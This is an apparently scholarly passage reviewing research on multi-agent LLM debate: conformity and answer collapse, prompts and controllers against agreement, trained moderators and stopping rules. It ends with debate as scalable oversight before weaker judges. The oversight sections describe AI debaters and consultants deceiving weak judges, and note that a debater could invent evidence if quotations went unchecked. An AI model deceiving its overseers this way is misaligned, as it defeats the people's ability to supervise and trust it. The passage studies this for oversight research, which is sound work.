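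Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In 12 multiple-choice settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. With private revision, fewer panels collapsed onto a wrong answer, but more ended up split three ways. When they gave each tie the credit that a random pick would earn, the difference shrank to between −1.6 and +0.4 points. Much of debate's advantage in these panels therefore came from settling splits. That matters less with ten copies, which seldom tie, and this may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Differences in models and prompts may explain the rest. Either way, a developer should try private revision before debate, because it takes little compute and is close in accuracy.

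### Prompts against agreement

The obvious remedy is to tell debaters to care about being right. Survey researchers have found that partisans answer factual questions more accurately when they earn money for correct answers. Wynn and colleagues imitated this by telling each debater that it would receive a payoff

$$p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

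and that its goal was to maximise the total. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, however many other debaters agreed with the one being tested, and in many cases they rose.

The comparison with surveys suggests why. A partisan may know the true unemployment figure but prefer to give another one, so a bonus can change the answer. A debater that switches because it takes two opposing replies as evidence is already trying to be correct, and a stronger incentive doesn't help it judge those replies. The result therefore counts somewhat against the idea that debaters knowingly give up right answers to be agreeable. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the payoff existed only in the prompt.

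*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* used prompts to set each debater's agreeableness to one of eight levels. These ranged from a "troublemaker," which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker," which puts harmony ahead of accuracy. The paper tried every combination of levels in two-debater panels.

| Pair on CommonsenseQA | No instruction (%) | Worst combination (%) | Best combination (%) | Better model alone (%) |
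|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen3-32B | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 | 85.5 |

Two peacemakers made the worst Qwen pair, so a developer should at least avoid asking both debaters to be accommodating. The gains from the best combinations are much less convincing. The best Qwen pair gained 0.3 points and the best mixed pair gained 1.1, but each was chosen from 45 or 81 combinations tried on the same questions, so some of the gain is probably luck. Even the best pair did worse than Qwen answering alone.

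The paper reasonably recommends combining a peacemaker with a troublemaker, since a debater that never yields can't accept corrections. However, the mixed pair did best with two troublemakers on CommonsenseQA. Agreeableness mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between the best and worst combinations of Llama and Qwen reached 5.9 points. In general, these prompts seem to worsen a debate more easily than they improve it.

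### A controller that came too late

A fixed instruction can't change during a debate, so another approach is to adjust the debaters' agreeableness as they go. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, with models that debated how to invest a portfolio. Most of the debaters were copies of GPT-5 mini with different specialisms, such as the wider economy, company valuations or price patterns. In each round, they proposed allocations, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own.

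The controller was a PID, the kind of feedback loop that keeps a car at a set speed by comparing its measured speed with the target. After every revision, GPT-5 scored each debater's reasoning and the program measured how much the portfolios differed. The controller used these figures to set how contentious the next round's criticism should be, on the same scale as Chang's SocraSynth.

The controller had almost no practical effect. In a five-round debate among four specialists, the share that each wanted to keep in cash ranged from 10 to 50 per cent at the start and from 55 to 61 per cent at the end. Their positions converged most between the opening proposals and the first revision. The controller could act only after measuring that revision, and by then the specialists had read one another's positions. Even aggressive prompts against convergence did not restore the differences.

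Besides the delay, the controller had a weakness in one of its inputs, the average quality of the reasoning, which stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 in that debate while the portfolios converged. A controller that aims for good reasoning has little to correct when the debaters give good reasons for the same cautious portfolio. The program could also end a debate early when quality was high and steady and the portfolios were nearly identical, which was the state Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

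Another intervention acted on the revision itself. Let $J$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the portfolios, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. After each revision the program calculated

$$\frac{J_{\text{after revision}}}{J_{\text{before revision}}}$$

and if the ratio fell below a threshold, it had the debaters do the revision again with an added instruction. Gentle reminders to stay independent made no measurable difference. A strict instruction that no portfolio could change by more than 10 per cent did. Over 35 market scenarios with two debaters, it raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) by 0.14, with a p-value of 0.028.

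When Huang and colleagues added a third debater, a risk specialist, the gain shrank to 0.04 and could easily have been chance. They think the cap had worked by stopping the technical analyst from adopting the macroeconomist's position. If they are right, it would help only that pair of roles. They also tested several other interventions, so one positive result at that p-value is weak evidence. The models may also have remembered from training which shares did well in those years.

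Still, unlike the failed prompts, the cap took effect at the revision where most of the convergence happened. A program can also check whether a portfolio has moved by more than 10 per cent more easily than it can check whether a debater has stayed independent. A debater choosing between two answers can't move by 10 per cent, so on such questions a cap would have to limit how many debaters may switch in a round, which these experiments did not try.

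### Filtering replies and undoing changes

A program can also control what the debaters read. Estornell and Liu propose "diversity pruning", which passes on only the replies that differ most from one another. In the worked example, it would show A its own reply and one of the two wrong ones. The odds would then stay at 2 to 1, and A would keep its answer. Estornell and Liu prove that pruning makes a wrong outcome less likely when at least half the debaters share the misconception. Pruning would also weaken a majority that is right, so it suits panels that share a misconception better than panels that are usually correct.

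Their alternative, "quality pruning", keeps the replies closest in meaning to the question. They report gains on four benchmarks from both methods and from a third that asks a model to refute misconceptions. But in practice the program compares embeddings of the text, and a wrong answer can be as close to the question as a right one. Becker and colleagues found almost no relation between embedding distance and accuracy in their experiment, which is a reason for caution.

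Showing debaters fewer replies, without selecting which ones, does little to stop them from adopting the majority answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen debaters on GSM-Hard adopted the most common answer 69 per cent of the time when they saw two other solutions, compared with 73 per cent when they saw nine. Debaters also leaned towards the solution with the highest stated confidence, which the program always listed first. A moderator could at least shuffle the order and leave out the confidence figures.

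The bluntest control is to discard what the debate has changed. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of their recorded debates and asked what would have happened if the program had always kept the majority answer from before the debate. This "freeze" would have prevented 251 collapses and lost 804 corrections:

$$\frac{251 - 804}{6525} \approx -8.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This policy would break even only if a collapse were 3.2 times as harmful as a missed correction. Another rule was trained to freeze only the models that had proved easy to sway in a test before the debate. When tuned for overall benefit, it never froze any.

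A more selective rule restored the original answer whenever the majority changed in the first round. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and undid 56 corrections, a net gain of 1.4 points. But all of the gain came from four models that collapsed unusually often. For the others, the rule prevented no collapses and undid seven corrections. A developer would need to know how a model's collapses compare with its corrections before using the rule.

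This replay is also the best evidence for debate, since it implies that debate beat the initial vote by 8.5 points across four small open models. Part of that gain may come from the scoring. When three copies gave three different answers, the program treated the alphabetically first one as the majority answer. If that answer was wrong and the debate later settled on the right one, the program recorded that debate had corrected a wrong majority, although there had been no majority. Private revision would presumably also have produced some of the remaining gain.

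### Where debate helps

The clearest gains come from logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues gave panels of debaters statements by players who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either, and asked them to identify each player's type. The debaters first answered alone, then discussed one player at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. The share of puzzles fully solved rose from 17 to 69 per cent with four players, and from 3 to 36 per cent with eight. The study had no control in which a debater worked through the players one at a time alone, and that might have produced much of the gain. A supervising model such as GPT-5 could also break ties.

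Even so, debate should do best on puzzles. Finding a consistent set of roles is hard, but anyone can check whether a proposed set contradicts a statement, so a correct objection is easy to recognise. In the notation of the three-debater example, $d$ is large and $c$ is small. Everyday questions offer less to check, and CommonsenseQA was the task on which every panel in Wynn and colleagues' experiment got worse. School mathematics fell in between, with six of ten panels improving. GSM-Hard fits this explanation less well, because its answers are also checkable, yet debate did no better than working alone.

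Initial disagreement helps a debate only by making it possible for answers to change. Wu and colleagues found that panels with no clear majority at the start ended about 8.5 points more accurate than others, after allowing for initial accuracy and other factors. In Li and colleagues' data, however, initial disagreement was also one of the best predictors of collapse. This makes sense because three debaters who already agree have little reason to change their answers, for better or worse. A moderator can therefore use early disagreement to identify which debates need attention, but not to decide which side to protect.

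Stronger models seem to conform less. When a debater in Wu and colleagues' puzzles belonged to a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role 34 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 30 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 4 per cent of the time in one of its teams. Li and colleagues likewise found fewer collapses in more accurate model families. But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B started with fewer right majorities than Llama 3.1 8B (45 per cent against 51) yet lost a smaller share of them (5.1 per cent against 8.5).

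More reasoning reduces the harm from debate, but also some of the benefit. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to medium, collapses fell from 43 to 33 in 2,000 debates and corrections fell from 78 to 49. Both still occurred in all eleven reasoning settings they tested. None of these experiments used a flagship model from 2026, so how much the strongest systems still conform is uncertain. If the trend continues, they should lose fewer right answers in debate, but they will also start with fewer wrong answers to correct.

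## Stopping the debate and choosing the answer

Debaters can give up a right answer if a debate runs too long, and a system can return a wrong answer while one debater still has the right one. Every system therefore needs a way to decide when to stop and which answer to return.

### Four common rules

The simplest rule is to give every debate the same number of rounds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) reports that early debates used two rounds and later ones three to five. A fixed number wastes rounds on easy questions and may still end the debate too soon on hard ones. Morandi tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K. Five rounds of debate took 15 model calls per question and scored 93.8 per cent on MMLU and 99.0 per cent on GSM8K. A vote on the models' first answers took 3 calls and scored 94.4 and 99.0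 per cent. Strong models have almost no room to improve on these tests, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions.

More rounds are worthwhile when the debaters have useful information to share. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of three to seven open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120B. Outside the coding tasks, the first-round majority was right about 39 per cent of the time and the final answer about 56 per cent. In some runs, only certain debaters could read the supporting documents, so the others could learn from those debaters. Nearly half of the debates contained at least one reply of "UNKNOWN", and part of the gain probably came from debaters that had no answer at first.

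Many systems stop as soon as the debaters agree. In the same experiments, debates that ended in agreement after one round were right 82 per cent of the time, and longer ones 46 per cent. Easy questions produce agreement sooner, so this gap doesn't show that long debates do harm. It does support stopping when debaters agree before reading each other's answers. Later agreement is weaker evidence, since one debater may have copied the other. In the invented exchange about shop prices, stopping at the first agreement would have ended the debate after round 2, when both debaters were wrong.

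A majority vote has the same weakness once the debaters have influenced each other, and it works only if their answers can match. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) consider a vote good enough for questions with up to five possible answers and recommend debate for those with 20 or more.

A prompted judge (one given instructions but no special training) can choose an answer that only a minority of the debaters support. But it has to recognise the better argument, and a small model often can't. When Llama 3.1 8B judged debates between copies of itself, it scored about six points higher than majority voting on MATH500 (difficult mathematics) but about three points lower on StrategyQA.

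### Errors in detecting agreement

A program that stops the debate when the models agree has to detect that agreement. In the standard set-up that Pitre and colleagues used, a separate model compares the answers after each round. It should treat an abbreviation and the full name as the same answer, but not two different dates.

Pitre and colleagues had models label the errors in 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A debate could receive several labels.

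| Problem | Debates | Share of failed debates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters agreed too early | 1,913 | 59.6 |
| The final step chose the wrong answer despite better ones | 219 | 6.8 |
| Agreement hid an unresolved conflict | 153 | 4.8 |
| The group treated different answers as the same | 55 | 1.7 |

Treating different answers as the same was rare, and a program can reduce this error further by comparing extracted numbers or option letters. It is harder to catch two debaters who give the same answer for incompatible reasons, because a moderator would have to compare their reasons too.

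In most cases of early agreement, the debaters had really agreed, so a better detector wouldn't help. The figure of 59.6 per cent is also probably too high, because the labelling model had been told that these debates failed, and any agreement on a wrong answer looks premature in hindsight. Pitre and colleagues report premature consensus in 71 per cent of failed debates and 20 per cent of successful ones, after adjusting for the mix of tasks, but the model that labelled the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended. When a model labelled another 304 debates without being told any of the outcomes, it found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between debates that reached right answers and debates that reached wrong ones. Early agreement may therefore be common in debates generally and a poor way to identify the ones that fail.

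Pitre and colleagues also trained a small statistical model to predict premature consensus one round ahead, using only the debaters' answers and stated confidence. It caught 69 per cent of the cases, and 60 per cent of its warnings were right. GPT-4.1 mini, which read the debaters' messages, did worse. No one has tested whether acting on such warnings improves the answer. Given the even split, a warning justifies checking the evidence, but not assuming that the answer is wrong.

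Stopping when the debaters are confident would be worse, because average confidence rose more in debates that ended with a wrong answer (10.5 points) than in those that ended with a right one (5.5 points). Final confidence averaged 89 out of 100 when the answer was wrong, only four points lower than when it was right.

### A moderator trained to stop

Hu and colleagues trained a moderator, Meta-Moderator, to replace these rules and decide both when to stop the debate and which answer to choose. The debaters first answer independently, then debate for up to five rounds. The moderator is given only the question and the latest round, and it writes either CONTINUE, or STOP followed by an answer. Its prompt forbids any explanation. If it hasn't stopped the debate after five rounds, the program prompts it for an answer.

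To train it, Hu and colleagues took 500 questions each from the training sets of GSM8K and MMLU. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated them, and the program saved every round as a separate example. It also checked whether either debater had the right answer in that round. The moderator never sees this information, but its reward depends on it. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{control}} + R_{\text{answer}}$$

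The format part is 1 for output that the program can read, and 0.5 for STOP without an answer. The control part is 1 if the moderator stops when a debater has the right answer, or continues when neither does. The answer part is 1 if the moderator stops and its own answer is right. For correctly formatted output, the totals are:

| Moderator's output | A debater has the right answer | Neither debater has it |
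|---|---|---|
| STOP with the right answer | 3 | 2 |
| STOP with a wrong answer | 2 | 1 |
| CONTINUE | 1 | 2 |

The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same example. The moderator makes eight attempts, and each attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

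Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a debater has the right answer. Out of eight attempts, four stop the debate with that answer (reward 3), two stop it with a wrong answer (reward 2), and two continue it (reward 1). The mean reward is 2.25, and the scores are about 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training here discourages continuing much more strongly than it discourages stopping with the wrong answer.

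This reward makes the moderator eager to stop. Let $p$ be the chance that a debater has the right answer, and $q$ the chance that the moderator picks it if so. Ignoring right answers that the moderator finds by itself, the expected reward is $1 + p + pq$ for stopping and $2 - p$ for continuing. Stopping is better when

$$p > \frac{1}{2+q}$$

A moderator that always picks correctly should therefore stop once $p$ passes one third. The threshold is 40 per cent for a moderator that picks at random between two answers. The reward doesn't account for the resources another round would use or whether it would help.

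Only the moderator is trained. Because the debates were recorded in advance, it can't learn how its decisions affect the debaters. It learns to detect whether a single round already contains the answer.

### What the training achieved

The table gives the percentage of right answers for Llama 3.1 8B. Each test used 500 questions, except AMC (competition mathematics), which has 83.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
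|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reasoning step by step | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Debate, majority vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Debate, stop at agreement | 81.8 | 22.9 | 27.2 | 69.8 | 64.0 |
| Debate, prompted judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, prompted moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Debate, trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

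The trained moderator scored highest on every test. On GSM8K it beat a single model by only 0.4 points, a difference of two questions, while the prompted moderator did worse than the single model. On MMLU it beat the single model by 4.6 points and the prompted moderator by 5.6, though chance could account for part of the difference. It was not trained on the other three tests, so some of what it learned carries over to new tasks.

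A vote can't settle a disagreement between two debaters, so it is a weak baseline in that setting. With three debaters, the trained moderator still beat the vote on all five tests, including GSM8K (83.8 to 77.4) and MMLU (66.0 to 62.8).

It did not win everywhere:

- With three debaters, the prompted judge and the prompted moderator both beat it on AMC (24.1 against 22.9).
- With Qwen2.5 7B in every role, the prompted moderator beat it on MMLU (70.6 against 69.8), and the prompted judge narrowly beat it on AMC.
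- When a smaller moderator, Llama 3.2 3B, directed the Llama 3.1 8B debaters, it lost to a prompted judge of the same size on AMC and MATH500.
- With Llama 3.2 3B in every role, a single copy that answered StrategyQA directly scored 66.0, and the moderated debate scored 56.4.
- With Qwen3 30B debaters and a Llama 3.1 8B moderator, a single Qwen3 reasoning step by step was slightly ahead on GSM8K and StrategyQA. The moderated debate led on the other three tests.

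Hu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from the extra training alone. They trained a single Llama model on the same questions with the same method, using the plain prompt rather than the step-by-step one. It scored 81.6 on GSM8K and 62.8 on MMLU, but only 4.6 on MATH500, where an untrained model reasoning step by step scored 33.6. A step-by-step model with the same training would have been a stronger baseline.

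The table also lacks a vote without any debate, since the vote it includes comes after one. The moderated debates used about 3,500 tokens per question on GSM8K and 4,000 on MMLU, eight to ten times as many as one step-by-step answer. A developer could use those tokens to generate eight or more independent answers and take a vote. *Debate or Vote* makes that the obvious comparison.

### Finding the answer and keeping it

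Hu and colleagues measured coverage, counted up to the point where the moderator stopped, and mis-aggregation.

| Test | Prompted: right answer appeared | Prompted: then lost | Trained: right answer appeared | Trained: then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 432 | 33 | 431 | 12 |
| AMC | 21 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| MATH500 | 180 | 25 | 187 | 8 |
| StrategyQA | 386 | 42 | 369 | 9 |
| MMLU | 385 | 77 | 351 | 15 |

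On the 500 MMLU questions, the prompted moderator ended with 385 − 77 = 308 right answers, and the trained one with 351 − 15 = 336. Accuracy is coverage multiplied by the share of available right answers that the system returned:

$$\frac{385}{500} \times \frac{308}{385} = 0.770 \times 0.800 = 0.616$$

$$\frac{351}{500} \times \frac{336}{351} = 0.702 \times 0.957 = 0.672$$

The trained moderator got 28 more questions right because it chose better among the answers given in the debates. A right answer came up in 34 fewer debates, partly because the trained moderator stops earlier, which the reward encourages. But the number of debates in which a right answer came up and the moderator did not choose it fell by 62.

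The moderator has to choose when to stop the debate as well as which answer to return. In one debate that Hu and colleagues describe, both debaters began with the right option, "friendship", but the prompted moderator let them continue. One debater then decided that no option fitted perfectly and settled by elimination on "luxury", which the moderator returned. This debate is counted as a lost answer, although the mistake was to let it continue. A moderator that reads only the latest round can't return an answer that the debaters have already dropped.

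For the prompted moderator on MATH500, the subtraction gives 155 right answers, but the reported score of 33.8 per cent means 169. Either the moderator produced 14 right answers that no debater had given, or the program failed to recognise them in the debaters' replies. The MATH500 counts are therefore less reliable than those for MMLU, which add up exactly.

To separate stopping from choosing, Hu and colleagues replaced one trained decision at a time.

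| Who stops the debate | Who chooses the answer | MMLU | StrategyQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 67.2 | 72.0 | 35.8 |
| Fixed at three rounds | Trained moderator | 63.6 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| Trained moderator | Prompted judge | 62.2 | 66.8 | 33.6 |
| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 62.4 | 66.2 | 29.4 |

Having a prompted judge choose the answer instead of the trained moderator lowered the MMLU score by 5.0 points, and fixing the number of rounds lowered it by 3.6. On StrategyQA and MATH500, fixing the number of rounds lowered scores more than using the prompted judge did. Stopping the debate and choosing the answer seem to depend on each other, since the trained moderator chooses well mainly in rounds where it would have stopped.

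The prompted moderator tends to let the debate continue, often for nearly all the rounds allowed. On MMLU it used 22,351 tokens per question, and training cut this by 82 per cent. Hu and colleagues report fewer rounds on every test after training, but token use rose by about half on AMC and slightly on MATH500. They don't claim that the trained moderator always uses fewer tokens.

The paper acknowledges that the moderator learns when to stop a debate, not how to steer one. It can't ask for a counterexample or have a debater check a calculation. If both debaters are stuck on the same mistake, it can only give them another round.

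### Stopping on measured signals

Chang's SocraSynth lowered contentiousness on a fixed schedule. Chang and Ethan Chang later built MACI, whose moderator responds to measurements instead. MACI's two dials set how hard the debaters challenge each other and how good an argument and its evidence must be before the moderator admits them.

Each debater gives a probability for every possible answer and cites its evidence. The moderator measures the disagreement $D_t$ between the two sets of probabilities, the overlap in the evidence they cite, and the quality of the evidence. A separate model rates the arguments. Leaving out the smoothing over recent rounds, progress on disagreement is

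$$r_D = \frac{D_{t-1} - D_t}{D_{t-1}}$$

A similar ratio measures how much the debaters' combined uncertainty has fallen. When progress stalls, the moderator lowers the contentiousness and may raise the standard for evidence. It ends the debate if both ratios stay low for several rounds, the evidence is good enough and at least 30 per cent of it is shared. A deadlock can also meet these conditions, and ending the debate is sensible if neither debater is changing position.

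Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 medical cases in which the models named a disease in their own words. The debaters were pairs drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | Right first diagnosis (%) | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1 | 6.8 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 73.9 | 92.3 |
| Debate with fixed contentiousness | 74.1 | 22.6 |
| MACI | 77.8 | 18.4 |

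This result is more encouraging than most because MACI beat a large vote with a fifth of the tokens. The size of the gain is less certain, because another table in the paper lists GPT-4o alone at 73.4 per cent, higher than the "best single model" here, and two of the three MACI pairs scored only about 75. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, since Chang and Chang removed the contentiousness schedule, the evidence filter and the weighting of debaters in turn, but never replaced the rule for ending the debate.

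Their dengue example shows another difficulty. Disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and the moderator stopped the debate. By the formula above, the last fall was 95 per cent, so disagreement had not levelled off. The diagnosis was right, but the fall in disagreement is poor evidence of that, because the moderator had lowered the contentiousness from 0.9 to 0.5 over the same rounds, prompting the debaters to agree more.

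*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies debates between models that act as judges, for example by grading answers or checking claims. A program stops the debate when the judges' collective behaviour becomes stable, instead of after a set number of rounds. The paper also proves, within its mathematical model, that debate makes correct judgments more likely than a fixed panel does. Debate adds nothing in the random-copying model described earlier, so the proof must assume that judges do more than copy. Stability is a good reason to stop, since the answer is unlikely to change, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right, because debaters who have all adopted the same mistake are also stable.

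Morandi's experiment tested whether a signal of agreement can also show that an answer is right. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 scored the debaters' agreement from 0 to 1. The program compared each score $s_r$ with two distributions from earlier debates, $f_1$ for those that ended right and $f_0$ for those that ended wrong, and added up the evidence:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

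This is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. If a developer accepts a 5 per cent risk of either kind of error, the debate stops when $\Lambda_R$ rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94. In one of Morandi's worked examples, a single score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing and leads to another round.

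On GSM8K the two distributions were far apart, with average scores of 0.85 for debates that ended with the right answer and 0.38 for those that ended with the wrong one. The program stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used about 4 calls per question instead of 15. Its accuracy was 97.0 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for both five rounds and the vote. The gap is probably due to chance, because stopping after one round is almost the same procedure as the vote. The judge's call added computation without any benefit.

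On MMLU, debates that ended in a wrong answer had an average agreement score of 0.95, and those that ended in a right answer had 0.93. The judge could detect that the debaters agreed, but its score didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. $\Lambda_R$ therefore stayed between the limits, and 99.5 per cent of debates ran to the maximum of eight rounds. The debates took 32 calls per question and did no better than the vote, which took 3.

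Morandi recommends checking how well the scores separate right from wrong debates before using the rule. This check would have exposed the problem on MMLU, but it needs wrong debates, and strong models produce few. Morandi used 40 questions per test. If these were as easy as the rest, they would have included two or three wrong debates on MMLU and perhaps one or none on GSM8K, so even the clear separation on GSM8K may depend on a single debate. At 99 per cent accuracy, the 50 to 100 debates that Morandi suggests for real use would include at most one wrong debate on average. A developer should choose questions hard enough for the debaters to fail often.

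## Debates held before a judge that knows less

In Irving and colleagues' original form of debate, the debaters argue for opposite answers in front of a judge that is weaker than they are or lacks some of their information. The method doesn't rely on the debaters agreeing. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Most experiments use a weaker model as the judge instead of a person because it is cheaper.

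### Why the truth should win

Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so a debater that expects to be caught does better by telling the truth. In Irving and colleagues' strict version, the judge doesn't have to assess the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one small part of it. If one debater presents a 200-line proof that the judge can't follow, and the other replies that line 57 divides by zero, the judge only has to check line 57.

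Debate works only if the honest debater finds the flaw in the opponent's argument and has a turn to point it out, and the judge can check the disputed step. Both may fail when a dishonest argument rests on a hundred plausible small steps, since the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. The theory's guarantees also hold only if the debaters have learned their best strategies through training, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Most experiments, including theirs, use debaters that have only been prompted.

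The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* distinguishes judges that lack information from judges that lack ability. The right quotation may be all a judge needs if it lacks information, but a judge that lacks ability can fail to follow the argument even when it has all the information.

### What the judge may do

The experiments differ in who chooses the answers and whether the judge can ask questions.

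| Protocol | Who argues | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two debaters with opposite assigned answers | Reads the finished transcript and picks an answer |
| Interactive debate | Two debaters with opposite assigned answers | Comments or asks questions after each round, then picks |
| Consultancy | One consultant, with an assigned answer that is wrong half the time | Questions the consultant, then picks |
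| Open consultancy | One consultant, which chooses its answer | Picks, in some versions after asking questions |
| Open debate | One debater chooses its answer and the other opposes it | Reads the transcript and picks |
| Proposer–critic debate | A proposer writes an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees | Decides whether the proposer's answer is right |

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, because consultancy removes the opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But a consultant with an assigned answer is wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot, so consultancy is easy to beat. Assigning answers also requires a model that will argue for a false one, and some models refuse.

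### Early experiments with hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future models that argue well. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argued over a question about it, while the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After every round, the judge wrote comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to stop.

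*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters. For each turn, the program generated 16 arguments and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the judges were people or other copies of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Who argued, and who judged | Debate (% right) | Consultancy (% right) | Judge alone (% right) |
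|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people (2023) | 84 | 74 | 50 by chance |
| GPT-4, judged by people (2023) | 78 | 80 | 50 by chance |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by people (2024) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 76 | 54 | 48 |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4 in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges chose correctly 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. Consultancy therefore became less reliable with more skilled arguers, while debate became more reliable. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is imperfect, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the experiment, when some of the participants had changed.

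Khan and colleagues found the same pattern within a single experiment. They compared 20 debaters that differed in their underlying model and in how strongly the program selected for persuasive arguments. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because they improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. With consultants, greater persuasiveness led to less accurate verdicts.

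These results depend on the hidden story. The debaters help partly by finding relevant passages for a judge who can't read it, which would help even a judge with no skill at weighing arguments. The dishonest debater also can't invent evidence, because the software checks every quotation. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, it could make up a different story in which its answer was correct.

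### Tasks where the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, and the other six included mathematics, logic and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

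Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma did better with a debate than alone, but all of them did better still when they could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than they did alone. Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as able as the debaters, so their arguments added little to what it could work out itself.

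They also examined what happens when the arguing model chooses its own answer. If it chooses correctly in a share $c$ of cases, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and rejects wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time ($c = 0.84$). In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. In an invented example, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers ($a = 0.9$) and rejects 10 per cent of wrong ones ($b = 0.1$) has an accuracy of 77 per cent. An open debate with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$ gives 75 per cent. The debate is slightly less accurate, but its judge rejects half of the wrong answers instead of a tenth. That matters if the verdicts are to train the model, because accepting a wrong answer rewards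 a mistake. The actual results followed this pattern, with open debate worse than open consultancy when the model chose correctly and much better when it didn't.

### What the judge's questions added

A judge that can question the debaters does part of a moderator's job, so these experiments also test whether a moderator's questions improve the verdict. So far they show no gain. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were exactly as accurate when they could question the debaters as when they only read the finished debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Model judges didn't benefit either. Because of these results, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues didn't test debates in which the judge asks questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, every judge could ask questions, so the study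 can't show what the questions added.

A likely explanation is that each debater already has a reason to raise whatever would hurt the other, so the judge has little to ask for. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to draw out the evidence alone, and judges often failed to do so. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge never obtained the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The result may also depend on the task, since a judge who hasn't read a story doesn't know which passage to ask about. The only evidence on code or logic, where the judge could at least point to a line, is a pilot run that also found no significant effect.

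### When a weak judge can use a critic

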